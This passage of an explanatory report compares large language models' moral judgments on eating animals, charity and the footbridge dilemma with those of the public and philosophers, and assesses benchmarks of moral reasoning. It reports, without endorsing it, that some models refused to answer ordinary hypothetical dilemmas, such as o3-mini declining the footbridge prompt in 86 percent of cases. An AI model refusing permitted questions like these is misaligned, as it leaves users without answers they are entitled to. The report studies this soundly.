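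The human figures come from only 282 people, 80 percent of whom had attended college. However, a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found similar averages, of 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm. On average, people in both samples slightly disagreed with both kinds of statement.

Philosophers of different schools have also taken the questionnaire, and Marraffini and colleagues found that most models matched none of the schools. A consistent utilitarian would agree with both kinds of statement, but none of the models with two usable averages did.

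### Where models would send the money

The two-prompt test on the Effective Altruism Forum was much smaller but used newer models. On 9 May 2026 its writer put two questions to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, some in more than one setting, which made ten configurations. The questions were where the model would give if it had money to give away, and which jobs are morally the best. The writer scored each answer for how openly it drew on effective altruism.

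| Score | Meaning | Answers on giving | Answers on careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Endorses effective altruism by name | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Endorses its approach without naming it | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | Approvingly cites a framework or organisation associated with it | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | None of these | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the ten answers on giving ranked global health first. On careers, seven put work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, and seven listed earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Even the three answers on giving that scored 0 ranked global health first or second, so the scores may understate how similar the recommendations were.

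This is thin evidence, because one person scored a single answer per question from each configuration, and the ten configurations came from only seven models, so they aren't ten independent opinions. The writer worried that the models might have used his location in the San Francisco Bay Area, where effective altruism is popular. A reader then repeated the question about giving through a service that doesn't pass on personal settings and got much the same answers. Another reader got similar recommendations from leading Chinese models.

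The results were weaker when the questions came from someone outside the movement. The writer had his mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, ask the free versions of three products the question about giving in her own words. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. One reader tried a more personal message from a parent who has just taken a son to hospital, realises that other families have fewer options and wants to help. In a couple of attempts, Gemini's replies contained nothing like effective altruism.

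That reader suggested that people rarely discuss donating to charity without a particular cause in mind, and that those who do are often close to effective altruism. If so, a model that recommends malaria nets may be giving the most common written answer to an unusual question. This seems plausible, and it would explain why a more ordinary request produced more ordinary advice.

We also can't tell from this test whether the models are more impartial than the public, because no sample of people answered the same two questions. Many people might also name an overseas health charity if asked where a spare sum would do good.

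The answers on giving are compatible with the low scores for impartial beneficence that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus received, because a model can recommend an effective charity to anyone who wants to give and still deny that people have a duty to give. The forum question is only about where money set aside for giving should go, while the questionnaire includes the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

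### Harming one person to save others

Models differ from the public more consistently on instrumental harm. In the Greatest Good Benchmark, nine of the 11 usable averages were significantly below the public's 3.31. Mistral 7B was level with the public, and Yi 6B was above it.

This result, unlike the one for impartial beneficence, holds for the most capable models tested, though Claude 3 Opus was only slightly below the public. The size of the gap depends partly on the temperature setting. When the team lowered it from 0.5 to 0, GPT-4's average rose from 2.04 to 2.48 and Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 1.65 to 2.34, but both remained well below the public's.

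The footbridge case tests a similar attitude with a single choice. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight newer models to analyse the trolley and footbridge cases, then pressed them to choose. Seven would pull the lever to divert the trolley. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro would also push the man, reasoning that the numbers are the same. The other six, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, would not push him, mostly because this would be direct or intentional killing. Mistral's model declined to choose in either case.

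So most of these models gave the philosophers' most common answer to both cases. They weren't simply unwilling to break rules, since all eight models questioned by Neuman and colleagues eventually answered that a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life when he can't afford to buy it.

But the wording can change the result a lot. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the footbridge case to four OpenAI models in four ways, 100 times each. The original prompt names the case, asks whether "I" should push, and tells the model to answer yes or no. One variation reverses the order of "yes" and "no", another describes the scene in full instead of naming it, and the last asks whether pushing is morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of all answers, including refusals, that favoured pushing.

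| Model | Original | Reversed order | Scene described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o favoured pushing in only one of another 1,000 answers to the original prompt. This strengthens the suspicion that it chose to push in the January 2025 test because of chance or that test's wording.

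The other models are harder to interpret, partly because some of them often refused to answer. o3, for example, gave no answer to the original prompt 55 percent of the time. Among its clear answers, o3 favoured pushing 11 percent of the time on the original prompt, 9 percent when asked whether pushing was permissible, and 61 percent when the prompt described the scene. On the same basis, 28 percent of philosophers would push. So o3 looks more reluctant than philosophers when the prompt names the famous case, but much more willing when the prompt describes it.

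One possible reason is that the name leads the model to repeat the standard answer from its training text, while the description makes it work through the numbers. Himmelreich included the description partly to test for this.

An act can be permissible without being something one should do, so GPT-4o-mini's jump to 92 percent is not necessarily a contradiction. But its answers are hard to trust, because on the trolley case it answered "yes" 91 percent of the time even after Himmelreich reworded the question so that "yes" meant not pulling the lever.

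Safety training may explain part of the models' caution. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of how groups of models judge moral dilemmas, predicted that models would be especially sensitive to active, personal harm because of their safety protocols. The refusals in Himmelreich's experiment fit this idea. For example, o3-mini declined to answer the original prompt in 86 percent of cases, but never declined when the prompt described the scene or asked about permissibility. A model can refuse to advise someone on killing a person without judging the killing wrong. GPT-4o, however, almost always answered with a plain "no".

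The footbridge case can't replace the scale for impartial beneficence. A model that answers against pushing may still give great weight to the lives of the five people on the track. Himmelreich also cites research in which people who gave the utilitarian answer to such dilemmas tended to be more self-centred or antisocial, not more concerned for everyone's good.

### Are models simply reformist?

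The table brings the three issues together. An empty cell means that none of the studies or polls discussed here gives a usable answer.

| | Eating animals | Helping distant strangers | Harming one to save many |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most people do | Eat meat | Give little to strangers abroad | *Empty* (few people ever face the choice) |
| What the public says | *Empty* (the polls ask other questions about animals) | Slightly disagrees with impartial beneficence (3.65 out of 7) | Slightly disagrees with instrumental harm (3.31 out of 7) |
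| What philosophers say | Omnivorism 48.0 percent, vegetarianism 26.5, veganism 18.4 | *Empty* (no figure for the whole profession) | Footbridge: don't push 56.0 percent, push 22.0 |
| What reformers say | Stop eating meat, or all animal products | Give much more, wherever it does the most good | Strict utilitarians would push |
| What models say | Divided in one test, mostly vegetarian or vegan in another | Smaller, older models agree with impartial beneficence; the most capable ones tested don't exceed the public; 2026 models recommend global health charities | Most reject instrumental harm more firmly than the public; most refuse to push, but wording matters |

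The first two issues give some support to the claim that models are reformist, but the third contradicts it. Strict utilitarians are reformers too, since they want people to give up the common belief that it is wrong to sacrifice an innocent person for the greater good. If models sided with whoever wants to change common morality, they would be more willing than the public to accept instrumental harm, but most are less willing.

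A narrower claim may fit better, that models side with reformers who want people to cause less harm and give more help, but not with those who would permit more harm. This would explain the models' lean towards vegetarianism, their recommendations of health charities and their refusal to push. It also matches Kirgis's finding that models judge violations of care more severely than Americans do.

Even this version has exceptions. Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 defended eating meat, and most models would divert a trolley towards someone who would otherwise be safe. In the forum test, only three of the ten answers on giving and one of the ten on careers listed animal welfare as a cause. Another reader asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot how they would distribute a million dollars, and none gave anything to animals. That reader wasn't logged in, so the models may have been weaker. Still, a committed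 campaigner for animals would have raised the subject without being asked. Models may reject eating meat when a survey makes them choose, but otherwise rarely bring it up.

Models may also side with philosophers rather than reformers. Most would switch the trolley but refuse to push the man, as the largest groups of philosophers would. But Neuman and colleagues point out that ordinary people typically distinguish the two cases in the same way, so these answers don't show whether a model is closer to philosophers or to the public. Claude's opposition to the death penalty separates it from most Americans, but doesn't show whether it is closer to philosophers or to reformers, because both groups tend to oppose executions.

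Eating animals is the only one of the three issues on which philosophers' most common answer defends a widespread practice that reformers condemn. On that issue, Freeborn's models sided with the reformers and the January 2025 models were divided. One issue is not enough to decide between the two explanations, especially when philosophers are so closely split on it. The questionnaire's statement that people should not favour those close to them may be another such issue, since most people favour their family and friends and some effective altruists object to this. If a representative sample of philosophers rated the statement, researchers could compare their answers with those of current models.

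## What agreement with either group is worth

A model that always answers that the death penalty is wrong disagrees with most Americans and agrees with most philosophers. Its answers also don't show that both groups are divided. Whether these are faults depends on what a model's answers should match. A tester might choose the majority's view, the experts' view or the whole spread of views, but people dispute the assumptions behind each choice.

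### Matching the majority

The case for matching the majority goes roughly like this:

1. A model that millions of people consult affects what they think about moral questions.
2. Nobody has a better claim than anyone else to decide what those people hear, so everyone's view should count equally.
3. If every view counts equally, the answer that most people give wins.
4. So the model should give that answer.

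The obvious objection to following the majority is that majorities have been badly wrong, as they were about slavery. They also change their minds, as Americans have about gay relations since 2001. A model that followed the majority would have changed its answer too, although nothing had happened that could make a wrong act acceptable.

A defender can reply that the argument is about fairness, not accuracy. Voters sometimes elect bad governments, but an elected government has a right to govern that wiser people who seized power would not have. And if the majority doesn't decide what a model says, a company's staff probably will, though they also make mistakes and users can't vote them out.

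This is a good reason for companies not to impose their own opinions, but it doesn't show that a model should adopt the majority's. A country needs a single law on abortion, and so needs a fair way to choose one when people disagree, but it doesn't need everyone to hold the same opinion. Democracies also give minorities rights and let people argue before they vote, whereas a telephone poll only records what people think when they are called.

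There is a separate argument that majorities tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered a group of people who judge a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 people will be right about 74 percent of the time, but if each has a 49 percent chance, that falls to about 26 percent. So his theorem supports the majority only on questions where we already have reason to think that people tend to be right. People also don't form their moral views independently, and those views would be even less independent if everyone consulted a model that repeated the majority's view.

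### Matching the experts

The case for matching philosophers starts from the idea of expertise:

1. Moral questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better than others at finding them.
2. Moral philosophers are among these people, because they have spent years on the arguments, know the usual objections and are practised at spotting contradictions.
3. Anyone who has to answer a question should defer to those who are more likely to get it right.
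4. So a model should give the answer that most moral philosophers give.

The second premise has attracted the most research. Psychologists found that irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, can change ordinary people's moral judgments. Some philosophers replied with what is known as the expertise defence, which holds that their training protects them from this. Tobia and colleagues argue that this defence succeeds only if philosophers' intuitions are different from other people's and better, which includes being less sensitive to irrelevant factors.

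In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical scenarios in different orders. The scenarios concerned three disputed principles: that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that luck can affect how wrong an act is, as when one drunk driver kills a child and another gets home safely. The order changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

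In a later experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording. They recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Some participants first saw a trolley case where they could divert the trolley, then one where they could push or drop a man into its path. Others saw the cases in the opposite order.

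Participants also answered questions modelled on a psychology experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. In that experiment, some people read that a programme will save 200 of them, while others read that 400 will die. The outcome is the same, but people are more willing to choose the programme when they read about the lives saved. The philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than the other academics, and neither expertise nor a delay for reflection reduced these effects.

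In the PhilPapers survey, seeing the footbridge case first lowered the share of philosophers who would switch the trolley by almost 12 points. Other pairs of questions showed no clear order effect, so philosophers' answers may be much more stable on other topics. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings.

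These experiments weaken the case for expertise but don't refute it. Philosophers could be as sensitive to order as everyone else and still be right more often. The experiments also used hypothetical emergencies, and a philosopher's view on abortion or punishment may depend more on arguments than on a reaction to a single case.

Disagreement among philosophers is a bigger problem for the expert standard. If five doctors recommend an operation and five advise against it, telling the patient to trust doctors doesn't help. Philosophers have a clear majority view on first-trimester abortion and capital punishment, but no majority for any theory of normative ethics or any position on eating animals. On most contested questions, then, a model that agrees with the largest group of philosophers still disagrees with many experts.

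Even when philosophers agree, their expertise may not be the reason. Their views on abortion, for example, are closely tied to their views on God. They also get little feedback on their verdicts. A doctor who chooses the wrong treatment may see the patient get worse, but nothing comparable happens to a philosopher who is wrong about abortion. Philosophers do get constant feedback on their arguments, from colleagues who are eager to find flaws. This suggests philosophers are a better standard for how well a model reasons than for which side it takes.

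### Reflecting the spread of views

The third standard starts from disagreement. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has worked on several tests of models' moral competence, follows Rawls in holding that people in a liberal democracy will disagree about deep moral questions. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he therefore asks whether a model's answer is reasonable, meaning that it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, rather than whether it gives the right verdict.

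Lazar's test allows a model to defend any position in that range. Under the stricter spread-of-views standard, a model serving people on every side shouldn't present one side's view as settled, so its answers should reflect the views that people actually hold.

A model can reflect public disagreement better by describing it in every answer than by varying its answers to match the polls. If it varied its answers, about half of the Americans who asked would hear that the death penalty is acceptable. This would correct the lack of variety in models' answers, but it would make little sense as advice, because each user would get a single firm opinion chosen more or less by lottery and would learn nothing about the disagreement.

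The main objection is that describing a disagreement involves taking sides too. Someone has to decide whose views to include. A summary of American opinion on the death penalty would show slightly more people accepting it than rejecting it, while a summary of philosophers' opinion would show far more rejecting it. Someone also has to decide which views to leave out, since few people want a model to set out the case for slavery alongside the case against. A developer who wants to include only reasonable views has to decide which views are reasonable.

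A defender can accept all this and reply that the standard still limits the developer's influence. Two people who disagree about abortion can often agree on whether a summary treats both of them fairly. This reply seems right for questions that divide the public, but it is less helpful for views held by only a small minority, as opposition to slavery once was.

An assistant can represent disagreement and still have a stance of its own, because describing other people's opinions and giving one's own are separate tasks. A teacher can explain the arguments about the death penalty fairly and then tell a student who asks that she opposes it. A model could likewise report that about half of Americans accept the death penalty and most philosophers reject it, then add that it finds the arguments against it stronger.

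A model that reports survey figures and then adds its own opinion would lose its neutrality, because some users would give its opinion more weight than the figures. A model that gives no opinion avoids most of this influence, but leaves a user who wants advice with only a list of arguments. Testers should therefore check the model's description against surveys and separately record which stance, if any, it takes.

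### Does agreement with philosophers show moral skill?

A model that gives the most popular answer among philosophers to every moral question in the PhilPapers survey may have worked through the arguments, or it may have learned the standard answers from text about famous cases, so agreement doesn't prove skill at moral reasoning. Nor does skill require agreement. Philosophers who defend eating meat and those who condemn it can be equally good at moral reasoning, though at most one side is right.

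Researchers have to look at the reasoning to measure skill. *Discerning What Matters* did this by giving six models and a group of lay people five tasks to do with a given scenario: identify the features that matter morally, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other people recruited online then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one on each task.

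In the first experiment, with 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios. The researchers removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, so respondents had to work out what mattered. They also added answers from moral philosophers.

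They calculated a strength β for each respondent, with the lay people's set at 0. The chance that judges prefer a model's answer to the lay answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). For the first task, identifying the relevant features, the table converts the reported strengths into these chances. A dash means no significant difference from the lay people.

| | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
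| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not included | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better than lay people at asking for further information. So the models' main problem was noticing what mattered.

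The reversal is real but modest, since even Claude's answers won about four comparisons in ten. It is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the new scenarios differed from the published ones in several ways and the second set of judges lived mostly in Britain instead of North America. Each experiment used 12 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. This doesn't settle the question of expertise, because the comparison was slightly unfair to the philosophers. For each scenario, the researchers entered the best of three philosophers' answers and the best of about five or six lay answers. The judges also weren't philosophers, and may not have rewarded the precision that philosophers value.

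A follow-up by much of the same team reaches a more favourable conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 scenarios with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, emotional stories and unrelated chats. They measured how similar the models' lists of relevant features were, using a program that turns text into a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers to the clean and distracting versions was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated scenarios.

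This suggests that distractions no longer make capable models lose track of what a scenario is about. But the comparison with unrelated scenarios is a weak test. A better comparison would be with the similarity between two answers to the same clean scenario. If that were 0.95, a score of 0.80 would mean that distractions had changed the answers considerably. The distractions did often change how many features a model listed. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model could also score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. No people answered these scenarios, so the test doesn't show whether the newer models would now beat the lay people.

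### Rating a model against an ethicist

A more famous comparison used *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and three co-authors compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

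The raters were members of the public, so the study judged an expert by something close to the majority standard, and its result does not show that GPT-4o is better at ethics than Appiah. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a crowd worker who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. Appiah attributed a similar result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", according to Penn Today. If he is right, people liked the advice partly because it resembled what they already thought.

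Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report that similar result in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, and they dealt with several of these problems. They point out that GPT-4o's training text may have included some of the columns in the earlier study. They used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters, who didn't know who had written the advice, included business students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

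Overall, raters preferred the model's advice in 57 percent of direct comparisons. The figure was 59.6 percent for lay people, 55.5 percent for ethics experts and 51.3 percent for business students. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, and the confidence interval for their figure runs from about 34 to 75 percent, so they may have clearly preferred either source. Raters were also choosing the more useful advice, which may not have had the better moral reasoning.

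Style is a problem in other studies too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model's advantage came from its style.

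### Scoring models with philosophers' checklists

Experts can also define good reasoning in advance. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should include for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Another model then checks answers against the list. Leading models satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of the weighted criteria. They did especially badly on logical reasoning, with an average of 41.5 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for avoiding harmful advice, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

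Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate the models. The models' essays were scored against checklists written by philosophers, and a good essay doesn't mention every consideration. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. For 100 dilemmas, three leading models' checklists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, while the same models' essays had scored 68 to 72 percent.

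This is good evidence that models can list the considerations philosophers have in mind, but weaker evidence of skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored only 53.5 percent. Either small models know nearly as much about ethics as large ones but can't use that knowledge, or a long checklist will match most of another one almost regardless of who writes it. It would help to have a second philosopher write a checklist for each dilemma. If two philosophers covered only 70 percent of each other's points, 89 percent would be impressive.

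Models also listed many points that the philosophers left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. About 80 percent of the difference comes from points about practical wisdom, framing and uncertainty, such as whether an answer separates facts from assumptions. On consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration.

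Finally, they argue that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rules by being too specific or combining several demands. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This process altered 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, but making a criterion more general also makes it easier to satisfy. On the rewritten test, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely separates them. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also scored on them. A panel of philosophers who hadn't seen the models' answers could check whether meeting the new criteria still requires good reasoning.

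None of these tests measures whether a model's moral judgments fit together, which Lazar considers more important for future work than performance on single cases. A model can give a philosopher's answer to each question without having a consistent view. MINT Lab describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated both abstract values and concrete acts. Their abstract ratings explained 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their concrete ones, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Newer models may do better.

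### What to ask of a headline

A headline that a model "agrees with philosophers" or is "out of step with the public" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. The following questions help to fill it in:

- Who are the philosophers or the public? "The public" may be Americans in one telephone poll, users of an internet forum or an average of many countries. The philosophers may be specialists in metaphysics.
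- Did the people and the model answer the same question, and was it about what is wrong or about what should be illegal?
- How many of the questions are about morality?
- How divided was the group? A model that agrees with "most philosophers" about the footbridge agrees with 56 percent of them.
- What does "agree" mean? A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be much harsher or more lenient.
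- Was the model giving its own view, predicting other people's or playing a philosopher? Only the first is a stated stance.
- Which models did the researchers test, how often did they ask, and did the answers survive rewording?
- If the claim is that a model reasons as well as an expert, who judged the reasoning, and could the judges tell good arguments from good prose?
- Why should the model agree with this group? Being out of step with the public is a fault if models ought to follow the majority. It may be a virtue if the majority is wrong, and the survey can't show whether it is.
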